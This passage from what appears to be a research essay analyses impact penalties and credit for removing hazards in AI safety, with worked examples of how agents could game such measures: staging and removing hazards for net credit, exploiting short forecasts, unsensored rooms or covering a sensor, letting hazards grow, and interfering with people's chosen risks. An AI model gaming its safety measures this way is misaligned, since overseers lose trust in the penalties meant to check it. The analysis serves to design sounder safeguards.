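However, every credit scheme meets this condition if the state includes a running count of steps, because the world then never returns to an earlier state and there are no loops. To avoid this, a designer needs a Φ that depends only on how dangerous a state is. With Φ = −H, the total credit over any route is at most the hazard level at the start minus the hazard level at the end. This also prevents an agent from earning net credit by creating and removing a hazard just once. The examples below use this stricter test.

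### Unequal rates

Suppose the agent's reward falls by *a* for each unit by which it raises H and rises by *b* for each unit by which it lowers H. Opening a valve raises H from 0 to 50, and closing it lowers H back to 0, so the round trip adds 50(*b* − *a*) to the reward. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.2, the agent gains 10 per round trip. A suitable Φ exists only if *b* is no greater than *a*.

In the extreme case, a scheme rewards improvements and never penalizes deterioration. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) proves that on any loop the gains in Φ equal the losses, so each is half of the total movement. An agent rewarded only for gains therefore receives half of all the movement it causes. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for progress towards a goal, and found that it rode in circles to collect the reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward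 Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to extra rewards that do not come from a potential.

A designer can create unequal rates by accident. A bonus of 5 for closing a leak, on top of equal rates, raises b to 1.1 when the leak is worth 50. A weight that changes during the job has a similar effect. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts its penalty weight as the system runs, and a full violation can raise the weight by 0.27. This is safe in that system because the penalty never rewards the agent. With a signed measure, an agent could open the valve at a weight of 1, losing 50, and close it at a weight of 1.27, gaining 63.5. If opening the valve counted as a violation, the agent would have caused the increase in weight itself.

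Setting b a little below a prevents this kind of profit but has a drawback, as the front-door example shows. A trip to the store is worth 8, opening the door raises H by 10, and closing it lowers H by 10. The charge is 1 per unit, and the extra step for closing the door is small enough to ignore.

| Refund per unit | Goes out and closes the door | Goes out and leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (stepwise, absolute) | −12 | −2 |
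| 0 (stepwise, truncated) | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | −2 |
| 1 | 8 | −2 |
| 1.2 | 10 | −2 |

Staying at home is worth 0, so the agent goes out and closes the door at any refund above 0.2. At a refund of 1.2, it also gains 2 each time it opens and closes the door without going anywhere. The two stepwise penalties are schemes with a refund of zero or less, so they never reward creating a hazard in order to remove it, and they keep the agent at home.

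A refund of 0.9 seems a sensible compromise for a single trip to the store, but it may discourage tasks that repeatedly create and remove a hazard. The agent gains nothing from creating and removing a hazard unless the designer's measure overstates the removal by more than 11% relative to the creation. The trip to the store incurs a penalty of 1, which is small enough for the trip to remain worthwhile. A cooking robot that has to light a stove fifty times would incur that penalty fifty times and might stop cooking.

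### Comparing only the next step

Suppose a designer leaves out inaction rollouts and looks only one step ahead, crediting the agent with the damage after a no-op minus the damage after its action. A vase stands on a shelf, and breaking it counts as a harm of 10.

The agent puts the vase on the conveyor belt. One step later the vase is still whole, as it would have been on the shelf, so the agent receives no penalty. The agent then waits until the vase is one step from the end of the belt and lifts it off. Doing nothing would have broken the vase, so the agent earns the full 10. If each round takes five steps, the agent can complete four rounds in a 20-step episode and earn 40. Krakovna and colleagues used rollouts to restore the missing penalty for putting the vase on the belt. Under a signed measure, omitting that penalty also gives the agent a net gain from creating and removing the hazard.

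The agent earns net credit because the hazard level rises while the agent does nothing. This can't happen with an exact H, since the hazard level already includes everything that will follow from inaction. With a cruder measure, the hazard level can rise during a no-op, and the agent isn't penalized for that rise because its action is compared with the same no-op. When the agent removes the hazard, it gets credit for the full level, including the rise.

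A designer can hold the agent responsible for the rise in hazard by basing its reward on the plain change in measured hazard from one state to the next. With a crude measure, only this method guarantees that rewards and penalties cancel when the agent returns to its starting state, because the negative of the measured hazard always serves as a potential function. In the vase example, the agent would get neither a reward nor a penalty for putting the vase on the belt or lifting it off, because no damage has occurred at either point.

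But then the agent would get no credit for a genuine rescue either. It would also be penalized for any damage that happened in its presence, including damage other people did, which would give it a reason to interfere with them.

Non-negative penalties also miss the delayed damage, but they don't reward the rescue. Under a truncated stepwise penalty, the agent can put the vase on the belt and take it off again without penalty, so even a small task reward for rescues would make staging them worthwhile. An absolute penalty is worse for honest agents, because it gives a penalty of 10 for saving the vase and none for endangering it.

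Raising the penalty weight is a poor substitute for rollouts. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch world, the model-free agent, which had no rollouts, left the switch alone only when the weight was above 1. At those weights, however, their agents never finished a task by reaching the goal.

### Rollouts that end too soon

The agent now has a forecast that covers the nine steps after each action. The robot opens a valve, and the leak will cause harm of 50 in 12 steps if nobody closes it.

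| Step | What the robot does | Steps until the harm | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opens the valve | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | Waits | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | Waits | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | Closes the valve | 9 | +50 |

The robot is not penalized for opening the valve, because the harm is too far in the future for the forecast to cover. Three steps later, the harm is within nine steps and the forecast covers it, so the robot earns the full 50 for preventing it and can then repeat the process.

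The robot can also earn credit repeatedly from a leak it didn't create. Suppose it finds a leak that will do harm in five steps, and it can tape over the crack so that the harm comes in 12 steps instead. The forecast after a no-op contains harm of 50 and the forecast after the taping contains none, so the robot earns 50 for taping. Three steps later the harm is within the forecast again, and the robot earns another 50 for applying fresh tape, whereas sealing the crack properly would earn it 50 only once.

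Lengthening the forecast does not solve the problem, because a forecast of w steps always misses a hazard due in w + 1 steps. Turner and colleagues report that their results did not depend on the rollout length as long as it allowed for the relevant interaction with the environment. That condition was easy to meet in worlds where the off switch took effect after two steps and episodes lasted at most 20. To meet it for a household robot, the designer would have to know the longest delay between any mistake and its consequences.

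Another repair is to end every forecast on the same date instead of giving every forecast the same length. If every forecast runs to step 9 of the job, harm due at step 12 never counts, so the robot is not penalized for the leak and earns nothing for closing it. Harm due before step 9 counts in full both times. The penalty and the credit therefore cancel, with Φ equal to minus the harm expected by step 9. Turner and colleagues describe their rollouts as running "until time step 9", which would fit a fixed date. Under this arrangement, the agent can still create any hazard that does its harm after the fixed date without being penalized, and taping the crack would still earn 50, though only once.

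Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over the whole rollout, with no cutoff, but their way of computing it works only in deterministic environments. With γ at 0.99, a harm that arrives 100 steps later counts only 37% as much as an immediate one.

With the discounting, an agent that does not discount its own rewards can still gain from creating and removing a hazard, but it gains less. In the 12-step example, the robot would be penalized 44.8 for opening the valve. If it closed the valve at the last possible moment, it would earn 50, for a net gain of 5.2.

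Non-negative penalties also miss hazards that would cause harm only after the rollout ends. Creating such a hazard incurs no penalty at the time, and a truncated penalty never penalizes it later, because by then the danger is part of the default. Removing the hazard still earns nothing from the penalty, so any gain has to come from the task reward.

### Discounting

An agent that discounts at γ = 0.99 values a reward ten steps away at about 90% of the same reward now. Suppose H is exact, the credits are plain differences, and ten steps pass between creating a hazard of 50 and removing it.

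| Order | Now | Ten steps later | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates the hazard, then removes it | −50 | +50 | −50 + 45.2 = −4.8 |
| Removes a hazard, then recreates it | +50 | −50 | 50 − 45.2 = +4.8 |

Under discounting, an agent that starts in a safe state loses by creating a hazard and then removing it, because the penalty comes before the credit. But an agent that finds the gas on, turns it off and later turns it on again gets the credit first. It ends with a net gain of 4.8, though the house is as dangerous as before. The interruption helps nobody if the explosion was not due for a thousand steps.

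This distortion is fairly mild, because the agent would earn more by turning the gas off and leaving it off, which is worth 50, than by switching it off and on at every step forever, which is worth about 25. The 4.8 matters when the agent has another reason to restore the hazard, such as an instruction to leave the kitchen as it found it.

The gain comes from an implicit running charge. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* splits the shaping formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) into a plain difference and a remainder that depends on the discount factor. With Φ = −H, the split becomes

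H(s) − H(s′) = [H(s) − γH(s′)] − (1 − γ)H(s′)

The bracketed terms cancel over a loop when discounted, and the last term penalizes the agent at every step where a hazard exists. For a hazard of 50, the penalty is 0.5 per step, so an agent that turns the gas off for ten steps avoids ten of these penalties.

A designer could keep only the bracketed term, but then, as in reward shaping, the credit would cancel completely and have no influence on an agent whose task never ends. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove that a reward gives all endless routes from the same state the same discounted total exactly when it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some bounded Φ. They call such a reward conservative, after the force fields in physics.

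The bracket is also risky if its discount factor differs from the agent's. Suppose the designer uses 0.99 in the formula but the agent adds up its rewards without discounting. Creating a hazard of 50 gives a reward of −49.5, each step of leaving it in place gives 0.5, and removing it gives 50. In an episode of 324 steps, the length used in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, an agent that creates the hazard on the first step and removes it on the last gains 161.5 in total. If the two factors can't be equal, the formula's should be higher, because an agent that starts in a safe state then loses reward overall by creating and removing a hazard.

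A better fix is to discount the forecast harm at the agent's own discount rate. Let D(s) be the discounted harm still to come if the agent does nothing from state s on, and let the credit be D after a no-op minus D after the action. Suppose opening a valve leads to harm of 50 ten steps later. The agent is penalized 45.7 for opening it. If the agent closes the valve five steps later, the credit is 48.0 because the harm is nearer. Discounted back to when the valve was opened, that credit is also 45.7, so opening and closing the valve nets zero.

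Unlike the bracket, this credit still motivates the agent. Over an infinite run, the discounted credits add up to the discounted harm under inaction minus the discounted harm that actually occurs, all divided by γ. The agent therefore earns credit for preventing harm permanently, but none for interrupting a leak if the harm still arrives on the original date. However, distant harm hardly counts. A harm of 50 due in 500 steps counts as only 0.3, so discounting suits tasks where accidents soon follow mistakes.

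Discounting can't turn a non-negative penalty into a reward, because the discounted penalty remains non-negative. An agent may still prefer to delay a damaging action, because a later penalty is discounted more.

### Gaps in the hazard measure

A house has gas sensors in the kitchen but none in the cellar. The robot opens a gas valve in the cellar, but the measured hazard stays at 0. After three steps the gas reaches the kitchen and the measured hazard rises to 50. The robot then closes the valve, and the measured hazard falls to 0.

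When the measure compares each action with the no-op, the robot gains 50 per round. It gets no penalty for opening the valve, because the measure doesn't cover the cellar. It gets none when the gas reaches the kitchen either, because that would have happened even if the robot had done nothing at that step. If the measure instead scored the plain change between states, the robot would lose 50 when the gas arrived, and the round trip would net zero. But the robot would also lose 50 if a neighbour had opened the valve.

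Lowering the refund rate helps only if the gaps in detection are unpredictable. If the sensors miss one leak in ten at random but always register the repair, the robot's average penalty for creating a hazard of 50 is 45. A refund of 0.9 per unit then reduces its average net gain to zero. But a robot that learns which room has no sensors will open valves only there, and then only a refund of zero removes the gain.

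An agent can sometimes earn credit without making anything safer, because the measured hazard can differ from the real one. If a robot puts a pan over a sensor, the measured hazard drops by 50 and the robot earns a credit of 50. It loses that credit if it lifts the pan, so it can't gain by covering and uncovering the sensor repeatedly, but it has no reason to lift the pan. The designer would need a second measurement that the robot can't reach, or an inspection at the end of the job.

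Setting the potential to zero in every final state also causes a problem here, as it did for the ignored leak. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* works through a navigation task that uses this reset and bases the extra reward on the distance to a goal. Stepping into lava ends the episode. At half the maximum distance from the goal, that step earns an extra reward of 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best ordinary step. Over a whole episode, the discounted extra rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the task reward distinguishes the two outcomes. A hazard measure with this reset would likewise credit the agent for a disaster that ended the job.

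Under a non-negative penalty, the agent can also create hazards without being penalized if the measure misses them. Relative reachability and attainable utility don't require anyone to list hazards in advance, so they may register a change in the cellar that such a list would omit, but only if the agent's model of the world includes the cellar.

### Letting a found hazard ripen

With the leaking stove, where H = 50, a robot earns no more on average by waiting for the leak to become more serious before closing the valve. Closing it now earns 50. If the robot waits, half the time a fire becomes certain unless it acts, H rises to 100, and closing the valve earns 100. The other half of the time the leak stops by itself and the robot earns nothing, so waiting also earns 50 on average.

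Exact values also reflect the danger of waiting. If a last-minute attempt succeeds only nine times in ten, the credit for it is 90 and the average for waiting falls to 45.

The robot may still gain by waiting if closing the valve takes effort. If that effort counts as −5, acting now is worth 45. Waiting is worth 47.5 if the last-minute attempt always succeeds, because half the time no attempt is needed. If the attempt succeeds only nine times in ten, waiting is worth 42.5. The robot waits only when waiting saves work without adding danger, and its owner would probably want the same.

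Suppose instead that the designer rates leaks crudely, by how they look, with 10 for a small leak and 80 for a large one. A small leak has a 50% chance of growing into a large one and otherwise stops, so its correct rating is 40.

| What the robot does | Credit with a rating of 10 for small leaks | Credit with a rating of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a small leak and closes it at once | 10 | 40 |
| Finds a small leak, waits, and closes it if it grows | 40 on average | 40 on average |
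| Makes a small leak, waits, and closes it if it grows | 30 on average | 0 on average |

Rating early dangers too low rewards the robot for letting a hazard grow before removing it, and for creating hazards to remove later. Rating them too high avoids both problems, but the robot then spends too much effort on small leaks that would have stopped anyway. If a small leak is rated 60, for example, the robot loses 60 for making one and earns 60 for closing it at once.

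A designer can check for the harmful kind of error without knowing the true harm. If the ratings are exact, an untouched leak's rating should stay the same on average, so if it tends to rise, the early ratings are too low. The check requires leaving some leaks alone, which is acceptable in a test rig but not in an occupied house. The designer could also credit the plain change in the rating. A robot that waited would then lose credit for the leak's growth, and its total would be 10 whether it waited or not.

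Krakovna and colleagues (2020) discuss a related case in which a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They would like to compare the agent's effects with what was actually going to happen on that occasion, rather than with an average over all occasions, but they say it is unclear how anybody could do this outside a simulator. For a staged hazard, holding chance fixed in this way would make the penalty for creating it and the credit for removing it cancel on every run.

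Under a non-negative penalty, an agent has no reason to let a hazard grow, because the penalty never rewards removing it. An absolute penalty increases with the harm a rescue prevents, so it discourages late rescues most. The incentive to let a hazard grow returns when a designer adds a task reward that increases with the size of the disaster averted, which is an obvious way to reward a firefighting robot.

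### Testing for staged hazards

The gains in these examples are calculated. The two papers by Krakovna and colleagues and the one by Turner and colleagues report no experiment in which an agent creates a hazard to earn credit from an impact measure, and their measures would not have rewarded doing so. The Vase and Offset worlds test whether an agent reverses a rescue it has already made. The closest observed behavior is the repeated rescues in Krakovna's first conveyor-belt world, where the gain came from the task reward.

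A slightly modified vase world could test the arithmetic. The vase would start on a shelf, the agent could put it on the belt any number of times, and the only reward would be a signed measure of harm. The experimenter could vary the length of the rollouts. If the vase takes 12 steps to reach the end of the belt, an agent with a moving nine-step forecast should learn to put the vase on the belt and rescue it repeatedly, while an agent with a 12-step forecast should have no reason to touch it.

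## Whether credit for removing hazards can avoid rewarding interference

A robot that closes a leaking gas valve and a robot that takes a diner's sushi off a conveyor belt both stop something that would have happened without them. Designers want the robot to close the valve but leave the sushi alone. An exact signed measure keeps the agent from gaining by creating hazards and then removing them, but it still gives credit for removing hazards the agent did not create. That credit may also give the agent a reason to meddle.

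### The formal definition

Krakovna and colleagues had described interference informally in 2019, and they defined it formally a year later. They start from a default policy, such as doing nothing, and set the task reward to zero, so that the agent collects only the added penalty or bonus. Let W(π) be the discounted total that the agent can expect from this added term if it follows policy π from the initial state. The term creates an interference incentive if some policy π has

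W(π) > W(default)

An agent without a task would then still have a reason to depart from the default.

The simplest example has two states, A and B. By default the world moves from A to B and can't go back. The agent earns a bonus for being able to complete a possible future task, which is either to reach A or to reach B. Holding the world in A keeps both states reachable. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, holding the world in A earns a larger bonus than letting it move to B, unless B is at least 100 times as likely as A to be the future goal.

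Capping the bonus at what the default policy would achieve removes the incentive to interfere in a deterministic world. The agent can do no better than the default on each future task, so no policy can have a higher W than the default policy. In the experiments, neural-network agents interfered with the sushi an average of 0.64 times per episode without the cap and 0.05 times with it. The cap did not change the number of side effects on the other boards.

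### Why a rescue counts as interference

The following result is new here, and its proof is short. Suppose a term pays nothing for inaction, so W(inaction) = 0. Suppose also that the initial state contains a hazard, and that some policy removes it and collects a net positive amount from the term. Then

W(removal) > 0 = W(inaction)

and by definition the term creates an interference incentive. A term that pays nothing for inaction therefore can't reward the removal of found hazards without creating one.

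Penalizing inaction doesn't avoid the problem. If the penalty is 20 for ignoring a leak and 5 for closing it, closing it still has the higher W.

Credit for removing hazards rewards interference almost by definition, because interference includes welcome departures from the default as well as unwelcome ones. The empathy term in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* rewards an agent for freeing a person trapped in a vat. By itself, that term creates an interference incentive, even though nobody would object to the rescue.

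Krakovna and colleagues accept that the default can have bad outcomes, but they don't count these as side effects, so their method gives no credit for preventing them. In the discussion of Vika's forum post, adamShimi asked whether an impact measure should judge the default itself, since letting someone die seems different from other kinds of inaction. Vika replied that if nobody had deployed the agent and someone had died in the meantime, the death would not be part of the agent's impact. This is a reasonable account of impact, but it doesn't help an owner who wants a robot to stop gas leaks.

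We can't tell a rescue from interference by looking only at the movements on the board. Krakovna and colleagues describe the vase world as the sushi world with a vase on the belt and no goal square. In both, the agent can take an object off a belt before it is lost. A term that depends only on which states the agent can reach must score the two cases the same. The cases differ because the owner wants to keep the vase, while the diner wants to eat the sushi.

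The hazard level H already includes some information about what people want, because a broken vase counts as a harm and an eaten meal doesn't. But people also choose to run risks. Suppose a climber has a 1% chance of a fall that would do harm of 1,000. Then H = 10, and under a signed measure a robot earns 10 for hiding her rope to stop the climb. To make the robot leave her alone, the designer would have to count what the climb is worth to her. Doing this for everybody would mean writing down most of what people want.

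### Four designs compared

Suppose an open leak adds 10 to H and a job lasts 20 steps. A designer could use any of these terms:

- A non-negative stepwise penalty charges the agent when its action raises H compared with a no-op, and never pays. It uses rollouts and counts only increases in H.
- A capped refund makes the same charge and returns it when the agent lowers that same hazard, up to the amount the agent has paid for it.
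- Full signed credit charges for every rise in H and pays for every fall, whoever created the hazard.
- A running charge takes a fixed share of H at every step, whoever created the hazard. With a share of one tenth, an open leak costs 1 per step.

The totals below leave out the task reward and discounting. In the first two columns, the house starts safe and the robot opens a valve at step 3. In the last two, the house starts with a leak.

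| Term | Opens a valve and leaves it open | Opens a valve and closes it two steps later | Ignores a found leak | Closes a found leak after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative stepwise penalty | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Capped refund | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full signed credit | −10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Running charge | −17 | −2 | −20 | −5 |

These totals show how each design does on the three tests and on interference:

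| Term | Repairs its own hazards | Gains nothing from staged hazards | Credits found hazards | Creates an interference incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative stepwise penalty | No | Yes | No | No |
| Capped refund | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Full signed credit | Yes | Yes, if H is exact | Yes | Yes |
| Running charge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns always match, as the result above requires.

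Under the non-negative penalty, the robot loses 10 for opening the valve whether or not it later closes it, so if closing it takes any effort, the robot has a reason to leave it open. Because the penalty can't fall below zero, the robot earns nothing for removing a hazard, whether it staged the hazard or found it. Doing nothing already gets a penalty of zero, the best possible score, so the penalty creates no incentive to interfere.

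Under a capped refund, a robot that opens a valve to cause a leak can recover its penalty of 10 by closing the valve. Staging the hazard therefore leaves it at zero at best, the same as if it had done nothing. If the robot finds a leak it didn't cause, it has no penalty to recover and so no reason to stop the leak.

Under full signed credit, the robot has the same reason to repair its own leaks, and it gains nothing overall by creating a leak and then closing it, as long as H is exact. The robot also earns a credit of 10 for closing a leak it finds and nothing for ignoring it, so the scheme rewards a rescue that is wanted but that also counts as interference under the definition.

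Under the running charge, closing any leak reduces the robot's charges. Creating a leak in order to close it only adds charges, which are never negative, so the robot can't gain from doing this even if the hazard measure has gaps. But a robot that does nothing in a house with a leak loses 20, so it has an incentive to act against hazards that other people created or chose. This incentive grows with the time left. With two steps to go, the robot avoids at most 2 in charges by preventing harm of 10, while in a job of 1,000 steps the same leak could add 1,000 in charges.

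Naiff and Goel reject the starting-state baseline because it leads to more stagnation than anyone would want in the real world. The running charge has a similar effect wherever ordinary life involves some danger, because it penalizes the robot until the robot ends that danger.

In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice invests $80 and expects a return that averages $100 with a standard deviation of $100. One AI assistant maximizes her average return minus a multiple of its variance. Once the weight on variance exceeds a small value, the assistant reduces or cancels her investment, and it never chooses a trade that would add a guaranteed $10, whatever the weight. Its objective treats losses that the assistant causes the same as losses that the market would have caused anyway. A running penalty on Alice's expected losses would have the same fault, and so would full signed credit if H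 counted her losses but not her gains.

### Keeping a separate account for each hazard

The capped refund requires some bookkeeping. For each hazard k, let Lₖ be what the agent has paid for that hazard and not yet recovered. If the agent raises the hazard by x, it pays x and Lₖ goes up by x. If it lowers the hazard by x, it receives the smaller of x and Lₖ, and Lₖ goes down by the same amount. Without discounting, the agent's total is always

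−(L₁ + L₂ + …)

No account falls below zero, so the total is never positive. Discounting can't make it positive either, because every refund comes after the charge it repays.

This holds even if the hazard measure is wrong. In the earlier examples, a robot with a signed measure gained credit because of short forecasts and a cellar without sensors. The measure missed the hazard's creation and then registered its removal. Under the cap, a hazard that the measure missed has an account of zero, so the robot gets no credit for removing it. But the robot then has no reason to close the valve in the cellar.

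The cap also favours prompt repair. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 50 for creating a leak that has a 50% chance of causing a fire with damage of 100. If it closes the valve at once, it earns back the 50. If it waits, half the time the leak stops by itself and the robot earns back nothing. The other half of the time, H rises to 100, but the credit is still capped at 50. Waiting therefore earns back 25 on average, whereas it would earn back 50 under full signed credit.

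If the designer counts all hazards in a single total, a robot can offset a hazard it creates by removing another. Suppose the robot can finish its work sooner by leaving the gas on in flat A, which creates a hazard scored at 10. Flat B has a gas leak, also scored at 10, that the robot didn't cause.

| What the robot does | Full signed credit | Refund from one pooled account | Refund from separate accounts |
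|---|---|---|---|
| Removes B's leak | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Creates A's leak | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Creates A's leak and removes B's | 0 | 0 | −10 |

With a pooled account, a robot that is going to remove B's leak can create A's first without lowering its score. This benefits the residents of B but endangers the residents of A. Full signed credit also adds everything together, but creating the leak in A still lowers the robot's score by 10, because it could have removed only B's leak and kept the credit.

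The pooled account passes the formal test for interference because its total is never positive. Yet once the robot owes 10 for flat A, it has a reason to look for hazards elsewhere and remove them, whether or not anybody wants them removed. The definition doesn't capture this incentive because it is based on an agent without a task, which has no reason to incur a debt.

### Does removing a hazard equal never having created it?

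The capped refund treats a robot that opens a valve and then closes it the same as one that never touched the valve. In *Offsetting Harm*, Deigan (2021) examines when moral philosophy supports treating such cases alike.

In Deigan's main example, a machine belonging to the evil B is about to give C a painful zap. The pain depends on the weight on a scale, which now holds seven pounds. A bystander, A, puts a red one-pound weight on the scale and takes a blue one off. Deigan thinks A acts permissibly, because C has no more to complain of than if A had stayed away.

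Deigan rejects the explanation that A prevented the harm, because the red weight is still on the scale when the zap comes and adds to the pain as much as any other weight. Somebody who unloads a gun before pulling the trigger, by contrast, does prevent the harm. A robot that opens a valve and closes it in time resembles the person with the gun, since its leak never hurts anybody. If it leaves its own leak open and reduces the gas from another pipe in the same room, it resembles A.

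Deigan proposes replacing the usual rule against doing harm with "Don't allow your net contribution to a harm be positive." An agent may therefore increase a harm if it also reduces that harm by at least as much before the harm occurs. The account Lₖ records something close to this net contribution, and the refund gives the agent a reason to bring it back to zero.

The rule supports separate accounts. In another of Deigan's cases, A stops B from zapping C and then zaps C at the same voltage. C is no worse off than if A had done nothing, but Deigan judges that A acts wrongly, because A is responsible for all of the new harm. In this order, a pooled refund would not cancel the charge for A's zap, because A has not yet been charged for anything when A stops B, so there is nothing to refund. But if A set up the new zap first and then stopped B's, the refund would cancel the charge, even if the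 new zap was going to hit somebody else.

Deigan would divide the accounts further. If one scale set the voltage and another set the length of the zap, A could not move weights between them without C's consent, even if the result was no worse overall. A designer who followed him would need a separate account for each aspect of each hazard, and have to decide where one hazard ends and the next begins. If gas spreads from the kitchen to the hall, for example, it isn't obvious whether the robot has created one hazard or two.

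These conclusions rest on the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. Deigan adopts this view for the sake of argument and says he has doubts about it. He also leaves it unclear why the identity of a harm should matter, so that A may swap weights on the scale but may not swap one zap for another exactly like it. He considers an explanation based on C's autonomy but finds it inconclusive. Someone who cares only about total harm could reasonably prefer full signed credit.

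A more practical reason for separate accounts is that pooling relies on the measure to compare unlike hazards. If the measure rates B's leak at 10 when the true figure is 2, a robot can fully offset a real hazard of 10 by removing a hazard of only 2. With separate accounts, an error about B's leak doesn't affect the robot's penalty for A's.

### When the default depends on chance

The proof that capping the future-task bonus avoids interference holds only in deterministic worlds. Randomness creates a difficulty in the earlier case of a visitor who knocks over a vase 10% of the time, because the robot should not interfere in those cases but also should not break the vase in the other 90%.

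Suppose a broken vase is a harm of 10 and the penalty counts only losses. If the designer samples the comparison world separately from the actual one, the vase breaks in the actual world but survives in the comparison world with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so doing nothing incurs an average penalty of 0.9. If the robot blocks the visitor, the vase stays whole and the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore gives the robot a reason to interfere, even though it never gives the robot a positive reward.

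Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to hold chance fixed, so that the visitor stumbles in both worlds or in neither. They suggest refining the definition in the same way. A term would then create an interference incentive if, for a given random seed (the number that fixes a simulator's chance events), the default policy is not the best one.

Lindner and colleagues discuss another idea, which they credit to Armstrong and Levinstein. It compares the probabilities of outcomes under the agent's actions with their probabilities under the baseline, instead of comparing two particular histories. In the vase example, this could mean comparing the expected harm under each action. Lindner and colleagues knew of no implementation of the idea.

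| What the robot does | Comparison world drawn separately | Same chance events in both | Expected harms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks the visitor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Blocks the visitor with a trolley that hits the vase 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Comparing expected harms makes inaction free again without a simulator, but it misses the trolley. The vase still breaks 10% of the time, so the expected harm is the same, although the robot now causes the breakage. With chance held fixed, the robot pays for the 9% of cases in which the trolley breaks a vase that would have survived. (If the robot blocked the visitor and then endangered the vase with a separate action, a stepwise comparison of expected harms would catch the second action.)

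Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected well-being between an action and the default equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. This average difference doesn't show how much harm the action does. In their example of two treatments, the first has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, and the second has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both raise survival by 0.3, so a signed credit based on averages would reward them equally. Richens and colleagues therefore give harm extra weight. An agent with their objective would still have a reason to cure patients it finds, so it would have an interference incentive by the formal definition.

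Harm and benefit are hard to estimate separately because each occasion shows the result of only one action. Suppose that, in the records, vases break 10% of the time both with and without the trolley. The share that break with the trolley but would have survived without it could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. The figure of 9% assumes that the trolley and the visitor hit vases independently, which can't be confirmed from the records. Li and colleagues have the same problem with medical data. They assume a correlation between the outcomes of two treatments and recommend checking how much the results change over a plausible range of correlations.

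Some settings allow narrower estimates. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that help human experts make predictions. Such a system can do harm only where the expert would have been right without it, and under certain assumptions observational data are enough to estimate or bound the average harm. A household robot would need comparable records of what visitors do when it does not intervene.

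Full signed credit would still give the robot an incentive to interfere even if chance were held fixed. The robot would still earn 10 whenever it stopped the visitor from breaking the vase. If it couldn't predict which visitors would stumble, it could earn an average of 1 per visit by keeping everyone out.

### Other sources of credit for found hazards

A designer who uses a capped refund can still reward rescues through the task reward, which the formal definition sets to zero. Moving the credit for rescues from the penalty term to the task reward may not change the robot's behaviour, but it requires the designer to decide and specify which rescues are part of the robot's job.

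Combining a capped refund with a reward for each rescue can encourage the robot to create hazards. If the robot earns 5 for each leak it closes, and the refund returns the penalty of 10 for opening the valve, it gains 5 by staging a leak. Under the non-negative stepwise penalty, it would lose 5. A designer who uses both should therefore withhold the reward for any hazard that the robot was penalized for creating. This would not solve the cellar case, where the measure never recorded a penalty. Rewarding the robot for each step at which the house is safe, instead of for each rescue, would avoid rewarding repeated rescues.

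Another option is a list of hazards that people have approved for removal. For each one, the designer could set an opening balance of credit equal to the danger at the start of the job. If a leak with a danger of 10 was already there, the robot would earn 10 for closing it. If the robot reopened the valve, it would lose 10, and closing it again would only restore that 10. Its total for a hazard could never exceed the opening balance, even if the measure missed a later reopening. Hazards off the list would start at zero, so the robot would earn no credit for interfering with the climber's rope.

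The list deliberately creates an incentive to interfere, but only with events that people want stopped. It also requires information about what should happen in a particular environment. Vika says impact measures generally try to avoid needing such information, since it usually has to come from people. A list of hazard types would also need exceptions. For example, firefighters sometimes burn down an old building for practice, and a robot with "house fires" on its list would have a reason to put that fire out.

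If a hazard appears after the job begins, the starting point for measuring credit has to be updated, and somebody has to approve the update. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a large impact penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of subtracting it from the reward. Subtracting an absolute difference discourages rescues, but using it as a signal would bring both rescues and accidents to the designer's attention. Krakovna and colleagues also mention a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in which the agent may change some features of its environment and asks a supervisor about the others.

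A gas leak may be too urgent for the robot to ask a person before acting. The designer could let the robot close a valve first and ask afterwards, since anyone can reopen the valve. The person also needs to know what caused the leak. Otherwise, they may approve credit for stopping a leak that the robot caused.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do one another favours, some of which can harm an absent team. In these risky cases, a penalty on harmful favours reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. The experimenters also tried an automatic check that reported downstream errors. One version identified the exact code that had broken a test. Their results suggest that this feedback, unlike the penalty,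 can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so.

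## Whether "doing nothing" is a usable point of comparison

Comparisons with the no-op and with the hazard level H both rely on the agent being able to stop acting without making things worse. A cleaning robot usually can, but a car on a winding road leaves the road at the next bend if the driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave this example in 2019 as a weakness of the stepwise baseline they were recommending, and Lindner and colleagues make the same point about a car on a highway.

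### A car on a winding road

Suppose an agent sets off in a parked car, turns the wheel at each of the next 18 steps, and parks at step 20. Once the car is moving, a no-op at any step causes an immediate crash with a harm of 100. Nothing else counts as harm, and β is 1.

| Term | Sets off | Each turn of the wheel | Parks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, one step ahead | 0 | +100 | +100 | +1,900 |
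| Signed, full rollouts | −100 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
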